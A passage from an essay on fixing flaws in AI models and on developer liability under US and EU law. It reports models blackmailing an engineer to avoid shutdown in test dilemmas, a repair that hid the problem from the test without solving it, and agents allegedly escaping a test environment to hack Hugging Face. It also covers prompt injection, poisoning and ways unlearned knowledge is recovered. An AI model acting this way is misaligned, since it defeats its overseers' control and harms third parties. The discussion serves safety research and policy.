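| Code patch | Rewrites the faulty lines | Often hours or days of work | The same mistake may exist elsewhere in the program |
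| Retraining | Corrects the data or method and trains again from the start | A whole training run | The new weights can have new flaws |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the existing model on corrective examples | A small fraction of a training run | The correction may apply only to similar cases |
| Model editing | Calculates a small change to the weights that alters one fact | Very little | Other wordings may still bring out the old fact |
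| Unlearning | Trains the model to lose particular knowledge | A small fraction of a training run | The knowledge may remain in the weights and return |

A repair also reduces the value of earlier tests. Littlewood and Wright, of City University's Centre for Software Reliability, describe a test for safety-critical software as a set number of cases that the program must complete without failure. If it fails, programmers remove the fault, and somebody has to decide how many failure-free cases to require next time. A reviewer may be able to argue that a small patch leaves most of the program unchanged, but fine-tuning can change every weight slightly. If a model fails on the two-millionth of three million planned tests and the developer fine-tunes it, the earlier passes are only weak evidence about the new weights. The developer also needs new test requests, since a model trained on the failed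 request may pass it without improving on others.

### When a repair fixes only the test

Anthropic reported a clear example of that last problem in 2025, when it found that models from several companies sometimes did harmful things in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to repair this in its Claude models.

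Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in situations that closely resembled those in a misbehaviour test. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

On the test, the problem had almost disappeared. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such a repair risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. The company had used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose blackmail rate was close to zero. That model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples.

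The researchers got better results from a less obvious repair, which was to train the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, where the model itself faces the dilemma and can act on it. The model did as well on the test with 3 million tokens of these conversations as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and it did best in the audits. The quality of the replies mattered a good deal. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the company's written principles.

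The improvement on the original test can greatly overstate p − q, so a developer deciding whether a measure is worthwhile should measure the improvement on cases that were not used in the repair. Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a single jailbreak.

Anthropic also has a likely explanation for the original fault. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the dilemmas gave the model tools to act with. Adding descriptions of tools to the existing training, even tools that the task didn't need, substantially reduced the misbehaviour. This fix takes little effort, but Anthropic says it wasn't clear at first what was causing the failures. Models across the industry failed in the same way, which suggests that other developers hadn't worked out the cause either.

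### Editing a fact

Model editing is the closest equivalent to changing one line of code. Part of a language model multiplies a grid of weights, W, by a list of numbers, k, that represents a subject such as a person's name. The result, Wk, carries what the model knows about that subject. To replace it with a new result, v, an editor can use

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (k·k)

where k·k is the sum of the squares of the numbers in k. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. ROME, a well-known method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, uses a refined version of this calculation.

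The edit's effect on other inputs is harder to control. For a different list u, the edit changes the result by (v − Wk) × (k·u) ÷ (k·k). If (k·u) ÷ (k·k) is 0.3 for a reworded question about the same person, the model receives only 30% of the correction and may still give the old answer. The same value for a question about somebody else means that answer shifts when it shouldn't. An attacker can also try wordings that the editor didn't think to check.

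In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal used editing methods, including ROME, to delete facts from GPT-J, an open model. They could still recover a deleted fact 38% of the time, by looking for traces of the answer inside the model or by rewording the question.

### Unlearning and how knowledge returns

Unlearning aims at a whole body of knowledge, such as how to culture a dangerous virus. One simple method reverses the usual training step for the text that the model should forget:

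new weight = old weight + (step size × slope)

This makes the text less likely instead of more likely. The developer alternates it with ordinary training on other text so that the model keeps its general abilities. But the method penalises the model for using the knowledge, so weights that still contain the knowledge but don't use it avoid the penalty just as well as weights that no longer contain it.

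Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They took a set of facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked about the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. If the knowledge had been removed, the model should have failed, but it recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

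Knowledge can also return by accident when people round a model's weights to 16 possible values, as they often do to run it on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning usually changes each weight only a little, to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can undo the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, for example, rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.5 either way.

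Later unlearning methods may hold up better than the ones in these tests. But asking a model about the knowledge it was meant to unlearn isn't enough to show that the knowledge is gone. The developer also has to try to recover it, as an attacker would.

Hidden knowledge may do little harm in a hosted model because the developer can prevent users from retraining the model. If the weights can be downloaded, anybody can retrain or round them.

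### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning something that would otherwise have to be removed later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filter ran a quick check on every document and a more careful one on those that looked suspicious. It added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

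They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on relevant text. The models largely resisted this through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pre-training had often failed within a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed the ones in this comparison by more than a factor of ten. Three hundred million tokens is equivalent to a couple of thousand books, and an attacker who has that much text on biological threats may not also need a model that knows the subject.

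By the standards of most safety measures, this is a small price for a large and lasting reduction. Three things limit it:

- **The filter removes knowledge, not tendencies.** It can't stop a model from flattering users or obeying an instruction hidden in an email.
- **A filtered model can still use what it reads.** When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, their models could work with it, as they could if a search tool had found it.
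- **Some people need the knowledge.** A filter that removes dangerous virology also makes the model less useful to researchers who develop vaccines, so the cost includes the value of answers that it can no longer give.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a possible way around the last of these. The method confines knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses to particular modules, which the developer can switch on or off. A company could in principle reserve such a module for vetted laboratories and publish the model's weights without it.

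Both methods require a decision before the main training run. Filtering adds about 1% to the cost if it is planned beforehand, but a developer who decides on it afterwards has to pay for a second run. The failures that filtering would prevent are therefore much easier to call avoidable if the danger was known when training began.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could replace the flattering GPT-4o within about a day because it ran the model on its own servers. After a developer publishes weights, people copy them to their own machines and other websites, and build new models from them. The developer can take down its own copy and publish a repaired version, but it can't delete everyone else's copies. When OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model in 2025 for more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company couldn't take the weights back once they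 were out.

Ordinary software has a similar problem, since many customers are slow to install patches. But a company with a vulnerable database has a reason to install the patch, because it is the likely victim of an attack. The same is true of a business whose downloaded model follows instructions hidden in emails. Somebody who wants a model's help with a weapon has the opposite incentive and will keep the old version, because the flaw is their reason for using it.

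This affects how much a developer should spend before release. Suppose a flaw does $200,000 of harm a month, and a $1 million check would find and remove it. The developer thinks there is a one in four chance that the model has such a flaw.

| How people use the model | Harm if the flaw exists | Expected harm that the check prevents | Is the check worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with a repair after two months | $400,000 | $100,000 | No |
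| Published weights, with old copies in use for three years | $7.2 million | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Published weights, but half the harm stops when a repaired version appears after two months | $3.8 million | $950,000 | Just short |

The last row shows why it matters who keeps the old copies. If the harm comes from accidents, many users will switch to the repaired version and the harm will shrink, but people who misuse the model deliberately won't switch, so the second row describes that case more accurately.

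A developer can reduce the uncertainty by hosting a model for some months before publishing its weights. Real use would reveal rare flaws that the tests had missed, and the developer could repair them while it still controlled every copy. The delay gives up some of the benefit of publishing early. Hosting also doesn't test the model against attacks that require the weights, such as retraining it to recover what it had unlearned, so the developer has to try those itself before publication.

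## What the law requires of a developer

A developer that skips an inexpensive check before publishing its weights may have been careless in economic terms and still owe nothing to the people it harms. American courts rarely make software developers pay for harm caused by ordinary bad code, though European law is about to go further. In the United States, people who want the law to treat weights like code are therefore relying mostly on a duty that reformers have proposed.

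### Why bad code usually costs its maker nothing

The main obstacle is the economic loss rule. Musser explains that it generally prevents people from suing over a careless act that cost them money but hurt nobody and damaged no other property. Courts have been willing to hear claims about a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart, a computer chip that stalled a truck in an intersection and a baby monitor whose alarm failed. Most software can't cause that kind of injury. When it fails, it leaks data, deletes files or shuts a business down, and the law counts those losses as economic. Some states apply the rule less strictly, but vendors also disclaim liability in their licences, and courts routinely enforce the disclaimers.

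If an injected instruction makes an agent email a company's customer list to a rival, the company will probably recover nothing in tort under the economic loss rule, because its loss is purely economic. The rule doesn't apply if a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide. American law is therefore more open to claims about harmful conversations than to claims about many flaws that a security engineer would call vulnerabilities.

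The attacker's involvement is another obstacle to holding a developer liable. Courts have refused to hold manufacturers liable for hollow-point bullets that a mass shooter used, fertiliser that terrorists made into a bomb and Tylenol capsules that somebody poisoned. But they sometimes require landlords to protect tenants against crime. In the leading case, a landlord who knew about a series of assaults in the building had stopped employing a doorman. Musser thinks liability for hacking would have to work similarly, with the court considering how foreseeable the particular attack was and how the developer responded to the threat. Prompt injection is highly foreseeable, so a model's developer could hardly claim that it didn't expect such an attack, but it might still show that it had responded sensibly.

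### Musser's malpractice rule

Most reformers would make developers liable for vulnerabilities but not for other bugs. Musser objects that both can do the same damage. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers spread the NotPetya attack through a Ukrainian company's accounting software, and in 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world with a faulty update. Each incident cost about $10 billion. CrowdStrike had cut corners, while the Ukrainian company almost certainly couldn't have stopped the attack, yet most proposals would expose only the Ukrainian company to liability. OpenAI would also avoid liability for the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because the flaw wasn't a vulnerability.

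Under a 2020 proposal from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, a vendor would meet its duty by releasing a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. Musser worries that this would encourage rushed patches that hurt customers more than hackers would have. Intel once fixed a flaw in its processors with a patch that slowed them by up to half. The deadline would suit models even less, because nobody has a patch for prompt injection. A developer would either be liable for a weakness it couldn't remove or have to ship a hastily retrained model that refused many legitimate requests.

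Musser would instead treat software development like law or accountancy, where clients can sue for malpractice even if they lost only money. Clients can't judge a professional's work, and the professional can promise care but not results. Both are true of software, and perhaps more so of weights, which even their developer can't check by reading. Experts would tell the court what competent developers normally do. To balance this broader duty, only customers and a few people close to the contract could sue. That limit would make it less likely that one flaw, repeated in every copy, bankrupts the developer, and it would protect people who give their code away.

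Musser sets aside the special problems of AI, but applied to models, this rule would let only people who have a contract with the developer sue. A bank that paid for a model could sue, but not a stranger whose address the model outputs or somebody who downloaded the weights for free. The rule would therefore seldom apply to published weights, where the developer's choices matter most. Musser accepts that any limit strong enough to prevent ruinous liability will leave some victims without a remedy.

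### What is a model's blueprint?

The economic loss rule doesn't block claims for physical injury, so the categories of products liability matter for those claims. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, which Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, treats as a departure from the product's blueprint. A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint itself.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from a product's intended design, and it can affect a whole batch, as when a contaminated vat spoils every bottle of a medicine. The fact that every copy of a model is identical therefore doesn't rule out a manufacturing defect, but it is harder to decide what the model's intended design is.

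| If the blueprint is | A manufacturing defect is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The finished file of weights | A copy that differs from the original | A download that somebody has tampered with |
| The training plan | A training run that didn't follow the plan | Google's penalty for shortcuts, applied to the wrong text |
| The behaviour the developer wanted | Any failure | Every successful jailbreak |

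The training plan seems the best choice of blueprint. If the blueprint is the finished file, even a botched training run counts as part of the design. If it is the desired behaviour, the result is Geistfeld's perfection tax. If it is the training plan, GPT-4o's flattery was a design defect, because OpenAI had planned to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. Most jailbreaks would also raise questions of design.

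Poisoned data is a borderline case. If the developer planned to train only on documents it had vetted, a planted document that its vetting missed is a departure from the plan, and the developer is strictly liable. If it planned to train on whatever its web crawler collected, the planted document is not a departure. A developer with a careful plan could therefore face stricter liability than one with a vague plan, although the vague plan would count against the developer in a negligence claim.

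### Alternative designs

The Third Restatement requires a victim who claims a design defect to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey calls this test especially demanding and notes that courts haven't widely adopted it. Most courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness in some other way, but a victim who can name a better design has a much stronger case under any of these tests.

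Musser doubts that the test adds much for code. Fixing a known bug usually costs almost nothing, so the main dispute is about how hard the developer should have looked for it. Intel's patch is one of the exceptions. Weights resemble Intel's processors more than ordinary code, because a developer may know about a weakness and still have to choose between a safer model and a more useful one.

Different training data is the most convincing alternative design when someone has already tested it, as researchers have done by removing duplicates. Victims don't have to train the better model themselves, because the Restatement's comments allow a qualified expert to testify without building a prototype. But an expert can't reliably predict how a model would behave after different training, so victims will depend heavily on published experiments.

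Another company's model counts as an alternative only if it would have done the same job at a similar cost, and a filter counts only if the developer runs the model itself.

Not releasing the model is the hardest option to treat as an alternative design. The Restatement has a narrow exception for products so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell them in any form, but a general-purpose chatbot is too useful to qualify. However, if the developer already has a safer model in service, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a victim could fairly call the older model an alternative design.

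The victim must also show that the alternative would probably have prevented the injury. Removing duplicates would meet this requirement, since it prevents about nine in ten recitations. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, choosing better weights prevented fewer than half of the successful attacks, while adding safeguards prevented most of them. Somebody injured by such an attack would lose a claim about the weights but could win one about the missing safeguards. So even if the law accepts that weights can be defective, the rules on causation will lead many victims to bring claims about the application.

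### When a warning is enough

A warning doesn't normally excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. According to the Restatement's comments, warnings are for the dangers that remain after reasonable design changes, which are roughly a model's residual risk. A company building an agent can act on a warning that prompt injection sometimes succeeds by limiting what the agent may do. The same warning in a chatbot's terms of use does little to protect a teenager who uses the chatbot, and nothing to protect people who don't use it.

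The duty to warn can continue after a sale. Sharkey argues that a developer can't ignore dangers that appear after release just because it tested its model beforehand and documented the results. In her example, a developer that learns people are retraining its image generator on abusive images of children may have to warn others or build in safeguards. Developers that supply a model for other companies' products may also be liable for a defective component, even if they tried to disclaim responsibility.

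It is difficult to warn people about weights that anyone can download, because the developer doesn't know who has copies. Announcing that a particular jailbreak works would also help those who want to misuse the model.

### Custom and published promises

A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will consider what other developers do. Musser proposes presuming that a developer who followed professional custom acted reasonably, though a jury could override that presumption in exceptional cases. American negligence law has long allowed courts to find a whole industry careless. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few owners supplied radios at the time. Similarly, a court could decide that a careful developer would have filtered anonymous comments out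 of its training data, even if no developer did.

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which state what tests they will run and what results would stop a release. A developer that skips a test required by its own framework will struggle to argue that the test was impractical. Meeting the framework is weaker evidence in the developer's favor, because the developer wrote it and may have promised very little.

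A developer can also be liable for false promises about security. Musser cites a 2024 ruling in the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the software company SolarWinds. The court held that misleading statements about cybersecurity can break securities law, but rejected the agency's claim that existing statutes required particular security measures. A developer could therefore face more liability for exaggerating its safeguards than for having weak ones, which gives it a reason to publish vague commitments.

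### The first American cases

The best-known American ruling about a chatbot concerned an app's design. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

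A missing age check is clearly part of the app's design. A model's tendency to encourage self-harm is harder to classify, because it results from choices about data and objectives but reaches the user as words. Sharkey described earlier lawsuits against social media companies as trial runs for such questions. Some courts let those claims go ahead when they concerned recommendation algorithms or missing safety features.

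State governments have since sued too. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes claims for negligence and strict liability as well as deceptive practices, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state's attorney general also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and over dangerous advice.

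California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is about security. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, while disclosing only 27 to the public. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

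OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The first point resembles NVIDIA's argument that a weakness common to all models isn't a flaw in any one of them. It wouldn't settle a negligence claim, just as the tug owners couldn't rely on what other tug owners did. It also doesn't explain why the test environment failed to contain the agents.

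California claims that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the community shares. The state hasn't sued for negligence or a defective product, so it doesn't have to show that different training would have produced better-behaved agents. It can point to weak isolation, poor monitoring and misleading statements, all of which OpenAI could have corrected without changing any weights.

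California is asking the court to stop the practices, make the defendants give up their profits from them, and order each defendant to pay up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum for two defendants would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, but $5 billion if each of a million people misled by both defendants counted as one. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, and the allegations remain unproven.

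### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products released on or after 9 December 2026. (The original wording would have left products released on that day under neither the new rules nor the old ones, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this.) Older products stay under the previous directive, but a model that its developer substantially modifies after that date counts as newly released.

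Suppose a company sells a home assistant, built on another company's model, that reads its owner's email and controls the heating. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, the assistant turns off the heating during a frost, and the pipes burst. In the United States, the owner could overcome the economic loss rule because the water damaged the house, but the attacker's role would make the claim difficult.

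European Union law gives the owner several advantages. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on the company's servers, and its explanation of the term includes AI systems. The company can't exclude its liability in the licence or reduce it by blaming the attacker. The owner doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data such as family photographs. Purely economic losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own, so somebody whose address a model outputs would have to rely on data protection law.

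The owner must still show that the assistant was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public has a right to expect or the law requires. A court can consider the assistant's security weaknesses and any ability it has to learn after release. The European Union adds that a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Listing possible failures in the instructions doesn't make a dangerous product safe.

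A rival's better product doesn't by itself prove a defect either, even if it was already on sale. The tests in which comparable models failed at very different rates therefore wouldn't decide the case, but they would help a victim in court because they could show what level of safety people had come to expect.

Several presumptions make the victim's case easier to prove:

- If the company fails to disclose evidence that the court orders it to produce, the court presumes a defect. A victim can obtain such an order by showing that the claim is plausible.
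- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example and adds that victims shouldn't have to explain how an AI system works inside.

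The company can rebut each of these presumptions, but it may have to reveal how it trained and tested the model. The presumptions therefore remove much of the difficulty of proof that leads others to favour strict liability for all harm.

The directive is less clear about weights on their own. It treats software as a product but excludes information, including "the mere source code of software." A file of weights might count as either. Once somebody builds the file into a product, it is at least a component, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product. But the component's maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product. The model's developer could therefore use NVIDIA's argument as a legal defense, saying that the assistant's maker should never have let a stranger's email control the heating.

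Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A university that publishes weights under an open licence would probably be exempt, while a company that builds a product on those weights would be liable for defects in them. A company that gives weights away to attract customers is a harder case, because a free product can still be part of a business.

### Can a known but unsolved weakness be a defence?

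Under the directive's development risk defence, a company avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is not a defence.

The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have fixed it. It therefore doesn't seem to cover prompt injection, which everybody in the field knows about. A company might still have to pay even if it couldn't have removed the weakness, so the directive doesn't use avoidability as its test.

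The company would do better to argue that there was no defect. It could point out that Britain's own security agency warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and argue that the public therefore has no right to expect an immune model. The owner could reply that the public is still entitled to expect the company to limit what such a model can do when connecting it to the heating. The owner's argument seems stronger for a home assistant, but the company has a better case with a plain chatbot, which can do little except write text.

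A company might also describe the defect more narrowly, arguing that jailbreaks in general were known but nobody could have discovered the particular wording that caused the harm. If courts accepted this, the defence would cover almost every attack on a model, since most successful prompts are new in some detail. It seems more natural to treat the general weakness as the defect and the prompt as a way of exploiting it.

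It is less clear whether the defence covers rare failures. At two cents a test, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100 million would cost about $6 million. Few developers would pay that, but the directive refers to what could be discovered with available knowledge and makes no explicit allowance for cost. The defence is much more likely to cover a backdoor that is cryptographically impossible to detect, at least if the company built it into a product unknowingly.

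A company keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that hosts its model has to keep up with research published after the model's release. If it released a model in September 2025 and still served it a year later, it couldn't claim that nobody knew 250 documents might be enough to plant a backdoor. The position is less certain for published weights, because the developer can offer a repaired file but can't make anyone install it.

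Member states may keep existing rules that exclude this defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions for particular types of product, if these are proportionate and in the public interest.

### Security rules that apply before anyone is hurt

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products that contain software. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. Its best-known requirement is that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

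The European Union requires this only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, so the Act doesn't necessarily ban every agent that reads untrusted text, as a literal reading would suggest. The Act also defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. A home assistant that can be fooled, but can't change the heating without its owner's approval, arguably has no such vulnerability. The ban will therefore probably lead manufacturers to limit what the model can do, as NVIDIA and David C recommend, more than to improve its weights.

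The Act may not cover bare weights. It applies only to products that people will foreseeably connect to a device or network, and it excludes medical devices and certain vehicles, which have their own rules. Software components that a company sells separately count, but the Act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights contains numbers that code uses. The Act much more clearly covers a program that includes the weights.

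Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality, and calls for measures against them "where appropriate". This requires sensible precautions rather than immunity, which is close to asking whether a vulnerability was avoidable. The Act would cover the recruiter's CV-scoring system because it classes recruitment as high-risk.

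Article 15 doesn't apply to weights alone, since the Act treats a model as only one part of an AI system. Separate rules do apply to the most powerful general-purpose models themselves, and since August 2025 these have required developers to carry out adversarial testing and protect the model's security. Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027.

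These rules also matter in lawsuits, because a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement and someone suffered the kind of damage the requirement was meant to prevent. If a manufacturer ignored a known injection attack, a regulator could therefore act against it, and the owner of the flooded house could more easily win a claim.

### What the American bills would change

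The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. It would let people sue in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or unreasonably dangerous products. They would have to prove one of these, so a developer wouldn't be liable merely because its model had caused harm.

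The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, also requires a defect, so it is milder than the strict liability the group wants for catastrophes. The bill covers models that can work across at least two areas of human thought and could cause death or serious damage if nobody controlled them. Courts would use the existing categories of defect, but would also consider how well the developer had tested the model and whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against jailbreaks, prompt injection and retraining. These factors largely concern the developer's conduct, so a claim would often resemble one for negligence.

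The bill would remove several difficulties in current law. A model's harmful output would count as the product of the model, which would avoid the distinction between design and content in Garcia's case. Developers couldn't argue in their defence that the model had acted unexpectedly. They would have to keep records of tests and incidents for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

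The bill also deals directly with published weights. A developer normally stops being the legal manufacturer when somebody else substantially alters the model and that alteration causes the harm. But this exception doesn't cover changes that the developer knew, or should have known, the release would make possible. Since people are widely known to retrain downloaded models to remove their refusals, a developer that published weights would usually remain responsible for harm caused by the retrained versions, provided the victim could show that the model was defective.

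Courts would judge defects by the state of the art at the time, so a developer could argue that nobody yet knew how to prevent a failure. But following the state of the art wouldn't protect a developer whose model didn't meet the bill's own standards for control, safeguards and testing. A developer with a known but unsolved weakness could still win by showing that its safeguards were as robust as anyone could reasonably expect. Only broader proposals such as Weil's would make a developer pay without proof of a defect or carelessness.
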